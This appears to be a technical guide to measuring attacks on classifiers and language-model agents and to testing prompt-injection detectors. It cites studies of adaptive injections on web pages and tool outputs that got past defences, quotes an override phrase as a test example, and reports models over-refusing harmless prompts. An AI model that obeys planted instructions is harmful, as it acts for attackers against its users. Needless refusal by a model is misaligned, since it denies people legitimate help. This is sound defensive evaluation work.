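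An attacker with an unlimited budget can change an image in any way, even replacing a cat with a dog, so accuracy should fall to zero. If it doesn't, the attack is failing to find changes that certainly exist. Pintor and colleagues ran this check with two attacks on ten images for each of six published robust classifiers. Both attacks failed on at least two of the ten images for every classifier, and on all ten for one classifier, so the researchers judged the six evaluations unreliable. The check doesn't show how much lower the true robust accuracy is or whether other attacks would have worked.

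Some faults are in the code that implements the attack. The PGD code in four widely used libraries returned the last image it had tried, even if an earlier one had fooled the model. Against a defence that randomly transforms its inputs, this discarded successful attacks on a third of the images. Another warning sign is an attack that succeeds against a simplified copy of the system but not the system itself. In the JPEG case this happened on 78% of the images, because the attack had been aimed at a model without the compression step. Passing every check does not show that a defence would withstand attacks that nobody has tried.

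### The same attack from different libraries

Two testers can report using the same attack but run implementations of very different strength. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine models. For each image, they recorded the smallest successful change found by any implementation. They used these results to draw the curve of robust accuracy against budget that an ideal combination of attacks would produce. An attack's "optimality" measures how close its own curve comes to this one, with 100% for a perfect match.

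On CIFAR-10, with a limit on the sum of all pixel changes, APGD, Croce and Hein's self-adjusting version of PGD, scored 90.9% in its original code and 26% in the ART library. ART restarted the attack five times by default and used up its passes through the model before it could explore small perturbations. On ImageNet, with a limit on the change to each pixel, the original APGD scored 39.1% and another library's version scored 97%, so the original code isn't always the safer choice. Those two versions used different measures of the model's error.

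The weakest implementation, one library's version of the BB attack, succeeded on only 38% to 43% of CIFAR-10 images even with an unlimited budget. In a 2025 summary of this work, Cinà and colleagues advise testers to audit an implementation before relying on it. A quick first test is to run it on an undefended model, where a working attack should succeed on almost every image. The report should name the library and its version as well as the attack.

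### Taking the worst case for each input

No attack in AttackBench reached 100% optimality, so a careful test combines several. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack for this purpose. It consists of four attacks: two versions of APGD with different objectives; FAB, which looks for the smallest successful change; and Square Attack, which makes random changes and needs only the model's output scores. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds.

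Counting an image as correct only if the model labels it correctly under every attack is stricter than reporting the lowest of the four accuracies. Suppose a model labels ten images correctly, one attack makes it mislabel images 1 to 4, and another makes it mislabel images 3 to 6. Accuracy is 60% under each attack, but the model labels only four images correctly under both, so the worst-case accuracy is 40%. The difference is usually smaller in practice. For one defence in the study, accuracy was 20.44% under the strongest single attack and 18.50% under the combination. Its developers had reported 52.4%.

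Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, on 49 deterministic models. Robust accuracy was lower than the developers had published for all but one model, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. The most consistent of the four attacks gave a robust accuracy no more than 12 points above the best attack's result on any model. Each of the other three was at least 59 points too high on some model, so a tester who used only one of them could have greatly overestimated a model's robustness.

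Randomised defences need to be tested differently because an attack may succeed on one run and fail on the next. If an image counted as broken after any success in many runs, the result would partly reflect luck. For these models, Croce and Hein averaged gradients over 20 calculations and chose, for each image, the attack that did best on average over five runs.

"Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks" describes AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. AutoAttack is not tailored to any particular defence, so a tester still has to add an attack that targets the defence's own mechanism, especially if the defence includes a detector.

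### How small chances add up over repeated attempts

Language models usually answer with some randomness, so the same hostile input may fail once and succeed later. Let p be the chance that one try succeeds. A single try fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent and p stays the same, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

chance of at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

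With p = 1% and k = 100, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. An attacker needs 69 tries for an even chance. To keep the chance of a success in 100 tries below 5%, the defender must reduce p to about 0.05%.

An ASR for one try is therefore not comparable to an ASR for many. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) discusses a published comparison in which a new attack method scored 89% and an older one scored 31%. The new method's score was based on the most promising of 392 responses to each prompt, while the older method's was based on a single response. An attack that succeeds on 1% of tries has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries, so the number of tries could explain the entire gap.

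Putting an average success rate into the formula is also a mistake if some inputs are easier to attack than others. The following three systems all have an average p of 1%:

| How the chances are spread over inputs | Inputs broken at least once in 100 tries |
|---|---|
| Every input has a 1% chance per try | 63% |
| Half have a 2% chance, half have none | 43% |
| One in a hundred always breaks, the rest never do | 1% |

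The formula is right only for the first. For the others its result is too high, because repetition adds little for an input that breaks immediately and nothing for one that never breaks. The tester should apply the formula to each input separately and average the results, or run the k tries. In an experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues with 100 prompts, the average success rate for one try stayed near 20% under most model settings, but the share of prompts broken at least once in 49 tries varied considerably.

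Independence can fail in either direction. If the system always gives the same answer to the same input, trying again achieves nothing. Different inputs that share a weakness may all fail together. A defender who blocks an account after several alarms also cuts the attacker's chances. But an attacker who learns from each failure does better than the formula predicts. The exact version covers all of these cases:

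chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_k),

where each p is the chance that the try succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed. Testers rarely know these values in advance, so it is safer to let the attacker make the full number of tries and count what happens.

### When an automatic grader counts the successes

With a language model, someone has to read each response and decide whether the attack worked. Testers often give this job to another model, which makes mistakes of its own. Here the grader's TPR is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its FPR is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. If the true success rate is a, then on average

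measured ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems each succeed half the time. The grader is 80% accurate on both, but the measured ASR is 46% for the first and 60% for the second. These figures imply that the grader has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. The second system looks less safe only because the grader makes different mistakes on its responses. They also cite a real case, a study whose graders often mistook one model's safe responses for harmful ones but rarely did so with other models.

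False positives matter most when real successes are rare. If the grader has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, a true attack success rate of 1% is measured as 5.9%, and a system that nobody can break still has a measured rate of 5%. Repeated tries make this worse. If the grader wrongly counts 1% of harmless responses as successes, and its errors are independent, an unbreakable system will appear to fail on 63% of inputs within 100 tries.

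Rearranging the equation gives an estimate of the true rate:

a = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In the example, (46% − 16%) / 60% and (60% − 30%) / 60% both give 50%. The error rates used in the correction must be measured on responses from the system under test, so people must check a sample for each system, and for each attack if the attacks produce different kinds of response. The formula covers one try per input. If the attacker gets several tries, the tester can have people confirm each reported success.

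### Web agents, and false alarms after hardening

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) tests agents that browse websites for a user. It places them on web pages with hostile content and measures the compromise rate, which is the share of runs in which an agent carries out the attacker's chosen action before a defence steps in. The rate comes from logs of addresses, actions and requests, so it needs no grader. In an earlier test of this kind, in October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested 12 text-based defences for language models and bypassed all of them.

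The fixed attacks were the same for every defence. The adaptive attacker knew how each defence worked, but not its parameters, and could revise a page for up to 10 rounds. Each figure in the table covers 540 runs, three on each of 180 pages. Browser-use agents receive a screenshot and a list of the page's interactive elements, while computer-use agents receive only the screenshot.

| Defence | Browser-use agent, fixed | Browser-use agent, adaptive | Computer-use agent, fixed | Computer-use agent, adaptive |
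|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | not applicable | 92.0% | not applicable |
| SnapGuard, which checks screenshots | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction, which checks each action against the task | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| WARD-2B, a model trained to spot malicious pages | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |

SnapGuard looked like the best defence by a wide margin until the attacker adapted to it. WARD-2B had cut the compromise rate to zero on pages from an older benchmark, but it barely helped here, even against the fixed pages. The choice of fixed attack can therefore matter as much as whether the attack is fixed or adaptive.

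Readers need the undefended row to interpret the others. About 11% of fixed attacks on the browser-use agent failed without any defence, so an 89% compromise rate with a defence is not evidence that the defence helps. Zhang and colleagues also warn that their rates are not upper bounds, since an attacker with more than 10 rounds might succeed more often.

They then retrained WARD-2B on their own attack pages. They measured false alarms on versions of the pages with a legitimate notice in place of the hostile one.

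| Agent | Compromise rate before retraining | After | FPR before retraining | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-use | 91.5% | 0% | 1.1% | 38.9% |
| Browser-use | 87.0% | 0% | 1.1% | 76.7% |

The retrained detector stopped every attack, but it also interrupted the agent on more than a third of harmless pages in one setting and more than three quarters in the other. Its FPR on harmless notices from the older benchmark also rose, from 0% to 45.6% and 42.1%. It seems to have learned to flag notices in general more than to single out hostile ones.

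The two zeros are also weaker evidence than they appear. The starting rates of 91.5% and 87.0% are for the fixed pages. Zhang and colleagues report no new adaptive attack on the retrained detector, so its compromise rate against an attacker who adapts to it is unknown.

Retraining a detector, lowering its threshold or adding a rule can change its decisions on benign inputs as well as hostile ones, so the old FPR no longer applies. After each such change, the evaluator should remeasure the FPR on benign inputs that include some resembling the attacks, and run a fresh adaptive attack on the new version. If Zhang and colleagues had reported their new compromise rate with their old FPR, they would have described a detector they never had, with no misses and 1.1% false alarms.

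## Choosing benign and hostile test inputs that resemble real use

A detector's false positive rate depends on the benign inputs in the test. Liu's *Passing the Test You Trained On* reports false positive rates for ProtectAI v2, a small model that detects prompt injections, at its default threshold. The model flags 0.5% of web pages, 1.2% of business emails and 9.8% of passages from README files (the descriptions that accompany software projects). It also flags 30.1% of the tool outputs from one set of simulated agent tasks and 66.9% of those from another.

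If benign traffic contains several kinds of input, the overall FPR is a weighted average,

FPR = w₁ × FPR₁ + w₂ × FPR₂ + …,

where each w is the share of benign inputs that are of that kind. With equal numbers of web pages, emails and README passages, ProtectAI v2 has an FPR of 3.8%. With nine emails for every README passage, it would be about 2.1%. Neither figure is any guide to its behaviour on tool outputs.

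The filters on commercial language models also respond differently to different kinds of input. In *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models can simulate text environments, Claude Fable 5.1 refused 374 of 526 items about code but only 11 of 334 about games. Nearly all of its refusals came with a notice about forbidden cyber content. In *EnigmaForge*, Eisner (2026) gave models harmless logic puzzles hidden in fictional letters and receipts. A content filter blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts, while Claude Haiku 4.5 answered all 600. Claude Opus 5 refused all 120 puzzles written in formal notation but accepted many of those written as prose. In *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), the same forty digits were never refused when written without spaces but were refused 44% of the time when written with spaces.

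### Ordinary and hard benign inputs

Ordinary benign inputs are typical of what a system receives, so the FPR on them shows how often most users will get a false alarm. Hard benign inputs, such as a request to explain why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky, are harmless but look hostile. They test whether a detector can tell an attack from a discussion of attacks. Both kinds should be in the format the deployed detector will receive, which for an agent usually means records and confirmations returned by software.

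*PIDS-Bench* measures ordinary and hard inputs separately. Its developers, Shire and Kim, trained a small language model, DeBERTa-v3, to detect injections, and it reached an F1 of 0.988 on held-out data. F1 is a common summary of precision and recall:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

A score of 1 means no misses and no false alarms on that test set. At a threshold of 0.5, the same detector did much worse on other benign inputs.

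| Benign inputs | FPR |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts from the held-out data | 1.2% |
| 872 hard prompts selected from public collections | 31.4% |
| 600 hard prompts written for the benchmark | 48.1% |
| Hard prompts reformatted, for example as software data or with an official-looking prefix | 81.1% |

Shire and Kim selected the 872 public prompts by topic rather than because a detector had flagged them, so they did not fill the set with known failures. They still describe the results as a stress test, because hard prompts are much rarer in most real traffic than in this set.

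Adjusting the threshold didn't solve the problem. With F1 kept at 0.95 or higher, the lowest FPR on the public hard prompts averaged 22.6% over five training runs. In one run, about a third of all the hard prompts scored above 0.9, well inside the range of real attacks. Security vocabulary alone can cause many of these false alarms. A simple list of suspicious phrases flagged 22.9% of the hard prompts, although it caught only 3.5% of attacks and raised no false alarms on the ordinary test prompts.

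Shire and Kim then added 419 hard benign examples to the training data. The FPR on the prompts written for the benchmark, which resembled the new examples, fell from 48.1% to 0.1%. On the public prompts it fell only from 31.4% to 31.0%, and the F1 on held-out data hardly changed. A developer who tested only on the benchmark's own prompts would have thought the false positives were fixed.

ProtectAI's detector flagged 8.3% of the public prompts and 41.0% of the prompts written for the benchmark, so public prompts aren't always the harder ones. An evaluator therefore needs hard inputs from more than one source and a separate false positive rate for each.

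### Replaying an agent's work

Liu needed tool outputs that were certain to be benign, and generated them with two benchmarks for agents. AgentDojo simulates office work, travel, banking and messaging, while τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Both include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls without a language model or any attacks, and saved what the tools returned. This gave 339 outputs from 97 AgentDojo tasks and 1,533 from 675 τ-bench tasks.

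To make hostile outputs, Liu planted attacks in the simulated data and ran the same calls again. In τ-bench, Liu put the attacks in product names, which a marketplace seller might control. Liu labelled an output hostile if it differed from the clean output of the same call.

An earlier attempt to label the outputs searched each one for the text of the attack. AgentDojo inserts line breaks into long text, so the search missed every output that carried one of the attacks and labelled them all benign. A detector that correctly flagged those outputs would have appeared to raise false alarms.

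Liu tested fifteen detectors on these outputs and on BIPIA, an older benchmark with injections planted in emails, tables and answers to coding questions. The table shows seven of the detectors. The FPRs are at each detector's default threshold, and the detection rates are at a threshold that gives a 1% FPR on the same benchmark.

| Detector | FPR, AgentDojo | FPR, τ-bench | Detection, AgentDojo | Detection, τ-bench | Detection, BIPIA |
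|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| JasperLS | 78.5% | 93.1% | 23.4% | 18.7% | 4.9% |

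PIGuard ranked first of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. Many of the false alarms were on plainly harmless text. For example, PIGuard gave its maximum score, 1.00, to a message confirming that a password had changed.

Liu compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. This takes every pair of detectors and asks whether two benchmarks put them in the same order:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs.

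Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. For false positive rate, tau between AgentDojo and τ-bench was 0.67, so about five in six pairs of detectors were in the same order on both benchmarks, ignoring ties. For detection, tau was 0.28 between the same two benchmarks, which could easily be chance with only fifteen detectors, and 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo.

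A team that finds that a detector raises few false alarms on one agent's outputs has some reason to expect the same on another's, but much less reason to expect a similar detection rate. Even for false alarms, only the detectors' ranking carried over reliably, and Prismor's false positive rate was seven times as high on τ-bench as on AgentDojo. Both benchmarks are simulations, and real web pages and software responses are messier. The attacks were fixed in advance, so an attacker who adapts to a detector would probably lower its detection rate.

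### What the detectors had already seen

Data leakage occurs when a detector's training data contains test inputs or close variants of them. It can make the detector score better than it would on new inputs. PIGuard's training data is public, so Liu could search it for material from the benchmarks.

PIGuard's training data contained 1,116 BIPIA inputs, including 65 of the 75 text attacks in the half of BIPIA set aside for training and none of the attacks in the test half. PIGuard scored 95.1% on the test half alone and 97.9% on both halves together, so exact copies explain little of its success. But BIPIA's developers produced both halves in the same way and planted the attacks in the same kinds of document, so PIGuard had trained on inputs similar to the test inputs. This common way of splitting data fairly measures performance on more BIPIA inputs, though not on an agent's tool outputs.

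The τ-bench attacks allowed a more direct check. Liu took them from InjecAgent, a collection of 62 attacks. PIGuard's training data contained 53 of these, but as short prompts instead of inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool outputs containing those 53 attacks and 55.8% of those containing the other nine. This shows no sign that training on the attacks helped, though a comparison with only nine new attacks could miss a modest benefit.

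Horizon-Labs, the leader on both agent benchmarks, had trained its detector on documents and tool outputs with planted instructions. Liu searched the five public datasets that supplied these examples and found no attack text from BIPIA, AgentDojo or InjecAgent. Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training data, and that having seen the exact attack matters less. This conclusion fits the results well, but the evidence comes mainly from two detectors, because the developers of the others did not publish enough to check. Liu also searched only for exact copies, which would have missed paraphrases.

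The hostile inputs should also vary in their aims. AgentDojo's attacks are all designed to make the agent take some action, such as sending money. BIPIA also includes attacks that contain instructions for a harmless but unrelated task. PIGuard caught 93% of these unrelated-task attacks, but no other detector caught more than 39%. A test made only of AgentDojo attacks would not have exposed this weakness.

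### Outputs, tasks, sessions and users

An agent may call several tools to complete one task. If a single false alarm stops the task, the user cares about the share of tasks blocked, which can be much higher than the FPR per output.

Suppose a task produces n benign outputs and the detector flags each one with the same probability, independently of the others. The formula for an attacker's repeated attempts then applies to false alarms too:

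share of tasks blocked = 1 − (1 − FPR)^n.

Liu counted blocked tasks directly, so we can test the formula. The 97 AgentDojo tasks produced 339 outputs, or about 3.5 each, and the τ-bench tasks produced about 2.3 each.

| Detector and benchmark | FPR per output | Tasks blocked, by the formula | Tasks blocked, counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2, AgentDojo | 30.1% | 71% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard, AgentDojo | 29.5% | 71% | 59.8% |
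| ProtectAI v2, τ-bench | 66.9% | 92% | 80.3% |
| ProtectAI v1, AgentDojo | 3.5% | 12% | 12.4% |

As with repeated attacks, the formula overestimates the share of tasks blocked when false alarms cluster in certain tasks. It also overestimates when some tasks are much longer than others and the tester uses the average length for n. Each false alarm can block at most one task, so the share of tasks blocked cannot exceed n × FPR. ProtectAI v1 reached this limit on AgentDojo, where its figures correspond to 12 false alarms in 12 different tasks.

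Even a low FPR can cause false alarms in many long tasks. With an FPR of 1% and 50 outputs per task, the formula predicts that 39% of tasks will have at least one false alarm. To keep that below 5%, the detector would need an FPR of about 0.1% per output. An evaluator who has records of whole tasks should count the blocked ones and use the formula only to predict the effect of longer tasks.

Companies sometimes count alarms by session instead. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, according to *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026). This figure includes sessions where the safeguards were right to trigger, so it isn't a false positive rate. It also counts a session with twenty alarms the same as a session with one.

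Averages over sessions can hide large differences between users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because it thought misuse could be catastrophic. A biologist could therefore expect to be blocked constantly while most other users noticed little. If alarms were instead spread evenly, with an independent 5% chance in every session, someone with 20 sessions a month would have a 64% chance of at least one. Counting alarms by user, and separately for each group or subject, would show how concentrated they are.

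### Test sets for over-refusal

Even without a separate detector, a language model can refuse a harmless request. Researchers call this over-refusal and measure it with collections of hard benign prompts.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts of ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, historical events and questions about fictional characters. One asks where to buy a can of coke. It also contains 200 unsafe prompts, made by slightly changing the safe ones, such as replacing "kill a Python process" with "kill a person". The unsafe prompts are needed because a model that never refused anything would get a perfect score on the safe ones.

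In XSTest, Llama 2 with Meta's original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%, often by objecting and then answering anyway. Its over-refusal rate is therefore 38% or about 60%, depending on whether partial refusals count.

Writing prompts by hand limits their number, so *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to generate harmful requests and rewrite them as harmless ones. Three other models then voted on whether each rewrite was safe, which produced a set of 80,000 prompts. The voting models wrongly accept about 16% of harmful prompts, so if 10% of the candidates were harmful, about 1.8% of the accepted prompts would be harmful.

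Cui and colleagues also made a harder set of around 1,000 prompts, each refused by at least three leading models. The set is useful for comparing models, but choosing prompts that models refused guarantees a high refusal rate. This selection probably also raises the share of prompts that are actually harmful, since models are more likely to refuse those.

The newest models have almost stopped refusing XSTest prompts. In August 2026, Jordan (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, 2026) ran six commercial models on several of these sets, including the more recent FalseReject. Two other models judged each answer, and the table counts an answer as a refusal only if both called it one.

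| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench, hard set | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, blocked by a separate classifier | 1.2% | 17.4% | 13.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

On the hard OR-Bench prompts, Claude Opus 5 wrote the fewest refusals of the six models, but a classifier run by Anthropic blocked another 17.4% of the prompts. With these included, its total was the third highest. A test of the whole product should count both, since the user is refused either way, but a developer who wants to fix the problem needs separate counts.

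The measured refusal rate also depends on how refusals are identified. Across all the study's prompts, including harmful ones, GPT-5 mini's refusal rate was 32.8% when measured by searching for typical refusal phrases, but 20.9% according to the judges. The search gave a higher rate because the model often opened with such a phrase and then answered. For Claude Opus 5, the search gave 7.0% and the judges 11.5%.

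XSTest can still be useful for testing added defences because it can reveal false alarms that ordinary questions miss. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested defences on language models that generate text by gradually filling in a whole passage. Two of the defences kept refusals below 1% on ordinary science, maths and coding questions, but raised the refusal rate on XSTest by 8 and 16 percentage points over the undefended model.

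Over-refusal also occurs outside text. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), which uses harmless audio that seems harmful, Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of requests and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.4%. Every model's average refusal rate fell when the audio came with a written description of the background.

Findings differ on whether models that refuse more harmless prompts are safer. Cui and colleagues compared 32 models and found a strong rank correlation (0.89) between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) compared 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between refusing harmless prompts and producing harmful content. One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts but still produced harmful content for 11.7% of harmful ones.

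Different definitions may explain much of the gap. Cui and colleagues measured refusals of both benign and hostile prompts, so a model that tends to refuse everything scores high on both. Al Hasan and Biswas counted harmful output, which a model can avoid without refusing. The models and prompts also differed. Whatever the cause, readers can infer little about a model's safety from a low over-refusal rate unless the same evaluation includes hostile prompts.

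### Building the two sets and checking for leakage

An evaluator can assemble the benign and hostile sets in seven steps.

1. Save inputs exactly as the deployed detector will receive them, including any formatting. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo outputs, PIGuard's FPR fell from 20.0% to 6.7% with almost no change in detection, so a test on tidied text can be misleading. If real traffic is private or doesn't exist yet, replay known-correct actions in a test environment.

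2. Draw ordinary benign inputs at random from this material, and keep a record of the task, session and user each one belongs to. Real traffic may include attacks, so have two people label a sample without seeing the detector's decisions. Shire and Kim did this for 200 of their hard prompts, and the two labellers agreed on 199. An attack mislabelled as benign raises the measured FPR if the detector catches it.

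3. Build a separate set of hard benign inputs from several sources. Choose them by topic, or by making small changes to attacks that render them harmless. Don't choose them by how the detector responds. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes 18 types of harmless prompt that look dangerous, made for training, and keeps only those that the target model answered properly. That makes sense for training data, but in a test set it would remove the very refusals that the tester wants to count.

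4. Make hostile inputs by planting attacks in copies of the benign ones. If the attacks come from one source and the benign inputs from another, a detector can score well just by recognising the source. Use several attack goals and every place where an outsider could insert text, and add attacks designed against the detector itself.

5. Keep each original input together with all its paraphrases and disguised versions. The whole family should go into the training data, the data for setting the threshold or the final test, never into more than one of them.

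6. Search the detector's training data for exact copies of the test inputs, then for near-copies. For one of their test sets, Shire and Kim removed inputs that scored 0.90 or more, on a scale from 0 to 1, for similarity to a training input. Such searches do not catch new inputs from a familiar generator, so include some from people and models that had no part in the training data. If the training data is secret, write new inputs after the detector's release and state in the report that nobody could check for leakage.

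7. Freeze both sets before testing and publish a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Record the date and the version of the detector as well, and repeat the test if an outside company runs it. The model that had refused 44% of the spaced-out digits in *Watermark Claims Under Test* refused nothing in four further runs in November.

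## Setting the alarm threshold

The acceptable false positive rate for a detector depends on the base rate, the share of incoming inputs that are hostile. Suppose a detector screens 1,000,000 inputs a day and 100 of them are hostile, a base rate of 0.01%. If it catches 80% of the hostile inputs and flags 1% of the benign ones, its reviewers receive 80 true alarms and 9,999 false ones every day.

The general formula comes from counting the same two groups. If h is the base rate, the hostile inputs that the detector flags make up h × TPR of all traffic, and the benign inputs that it flags make up (1 − h) × FPR. Precision is the first group's share of the total:

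precision = h × TPR / [h × TPR + (1 − h) × FPR].

This is Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of an alarm given an attack into the probability of an attack given an alarm.

| | TPR | FPR | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose threshold | 80% | 1% | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| Stricter | 80% | 0.05% | 80 | 500 | 14% |
| Strictest | 80% | 0.01% | 80 | 100 | 44% |
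| Loose threshold, after an attack | 20% | 1% | 20 | 9,999 | 0.2% |

Lowering the FPR raises precision far more than raising the TPR does. If the detector with the loose threshold caught every attack, its precision would rise only from 0.79% to 0.99%, whereas cutting its FPR to 0.05% would multiply its precision by 17. When attacks are rare, about half the alarms are true if the FPR equals h × TPR, which is 0.008% here.

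In the last row, an attacker has learned to disguise hostile inputs. The detector now misses 80 of them a day instead of 20, but the total number of alarms falls only from 10,079 to 10,019, so a team that watches the volume of alarms would not notice.

The table keeps the TPR at 80% to isolate the effect of false alarms, although a stricter threshold would usually lower the TPR too.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

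In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) applied this arithmetic to software that searches records of computer activity for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is the habit of ignoring the base rate when judging probabilities. Axelsson's first example is a medical test that is correct for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

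Axelsson imagined a small computer network with a couple of dozen users that produces 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, make 20 of those records, or 0.002%, hostile. At a false positive rate of 0.001%, a detector that caught every intrusion would have a precision (the share of alarms that are real) of about two thirds, and one that caught 70% would have a precision of 58%. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, precision would be about 2% even if the detector missed nothing.

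If ten records count as one event, that last setting produces 100 false alarms a day. One security officer might have time to check them all, but Axelsson expected the officer to stop caring well before alarms became that frequent. He concluded that a useful detector needs an FPR of about 1 in 100,000 events, and that false alarms limit such a system more than missed attacks do.

A longer version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), compared this requirement with published test results. One group of detectors, including all those that looked for unusual behaviour, had FPRs at least ten times too high. A few others came close to the required rate, but Axelsson doubted that their results would carry over to real networks.

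The target false positive rate depends on the assumed numbers of records and intrusions, as Axelsson acknowledged. It also depends on the unit of analysis, because counting whole sessions instead of log records changes the base rate on the same network.

Ulvila and Gaffney (2003) argued in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* that choosing a threshold to meet a required false alarm level ignores the costs of missed intrusions and false alarms. They used data from a US military test with 43 attempted intrusions in 660,000 network sessions. If a missed intrusion costs 500 times as much as a false alarm, the setting with the lowest expected cost for one of their detectors has a TPR of 72% and an FPR of 0.015%. Bayes' rule gives a precision of about 24% at that setting. A detector can therefore be worth running even when about three in four of its alarms are false, provided that someone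 checks them.

Precision is also a bad target by itself. Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006), in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, point out that precision approaches its maximum as the FPR goes to zero, even if the TPR goes to zero too. A detector that raises only one alarm a year has a precision of 100% if that alarm is correct, even if it misses every other attack. They propose plotting the detection rate against precision at the base rate the owner expects.

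The share of unflagged inputs that are benign is even less informative. It is 99.998% with the loose threshold above, but it would be 99.99% without any detector.

More than twenty years later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found that researchers were still publishing detectors with unworkable false alarm rates. Erbacher considered a network that received 2.5 terabytes a day, or about 120 million packets an hour. A detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of them raises about 443,000 false alarms an hour. An analyst can check about 12 alerts an hour, so the network would need almost 37,000 analysts on every shift. In practice, analysts would group packets before reviewing them, but even if that cut the work a hundredfold, the network would still need 369 analysts on every shift.

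Erbacher also found that papers use "false alarm rate" for different quantities. For the loose threshold above, the term could mean the FPR (1%), the share of alarms that are false (99.2%), the share of attacks missed (20%), or the average of the FPR and the miss rate (10.5%), depending on the paper. Anyone basing a staffing plan on a published false alarm rate should check the formula first.

### ROC curves and AUROC

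A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR for every possible threshold. The curve starts at (0, 0), where the threshold is above every score and the detector flags nothing. As the threshold falls, each newly flagged hostile input moves the curve up and each newly flagged benign input moves it to the right, until the detector flags everything at (1, 1). A detector that scores inputs at random follows the diagonal.

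AUROC is the area under this curve. Each benign input adds a thin vertical strip whose height is the share of hostile inputs that score above that benign input. The strips add up to the probability that a random hostile input scores above a random benign one, with ties counting as half.

AUROC is also the average TPR over all FPRs from 0% to 100%, weighted equally. The range from 0% to 1% therefore gets only a hundredth of the weight, so a detector could detect no attacks at any FPR below 1% and still have an AUROC of almost 0.99. Half of the weight goes to thresholds that nobody would use because they would flag more than half of all benign inputs.

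AUROC can be misleading when the FPR must be low, as two hypothetical detectors show. The first scores 80% of hostile inputs above every benign input and can't tell the other 20% from benign ones. Its AUROC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90, and it catches about 80% of attacks at an FPR of 1%. The second scores every hostile input above 95% of the benign inputs but below the remaining 5%. Its AUROC is higher, at 0.95, but it catches no attacks until the FPR reaches 5%.

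In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu tested small prompt-injection detectors on agents' tool outputs. Liu tried giving one of them, Sheltron, the user's request along with each output, which might help it recognise instructions unrelated to the task. On AgentDojo, a simulated office benchmark, this raised Sheltron's AUROC from 0.86 to 0.91 but lowered its detection rate at a 1% false positive rate from 20.1% to 9.0%.

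The two ROC curves must cross. Sheltron did better with the request at thresholds that flag many benign outputs, and worse at the strict threshold an agent would need. A developer who compared only the AUROCs on AgentDojo would have included the request. On the customer-service benchmark, τ-bench, Sheltron's detection rate at 1% FPR also fell, from 95.2% to 65.4%, and its FPR at the default threshold rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe this way of using it, so the inputs may have been unlike its training data.

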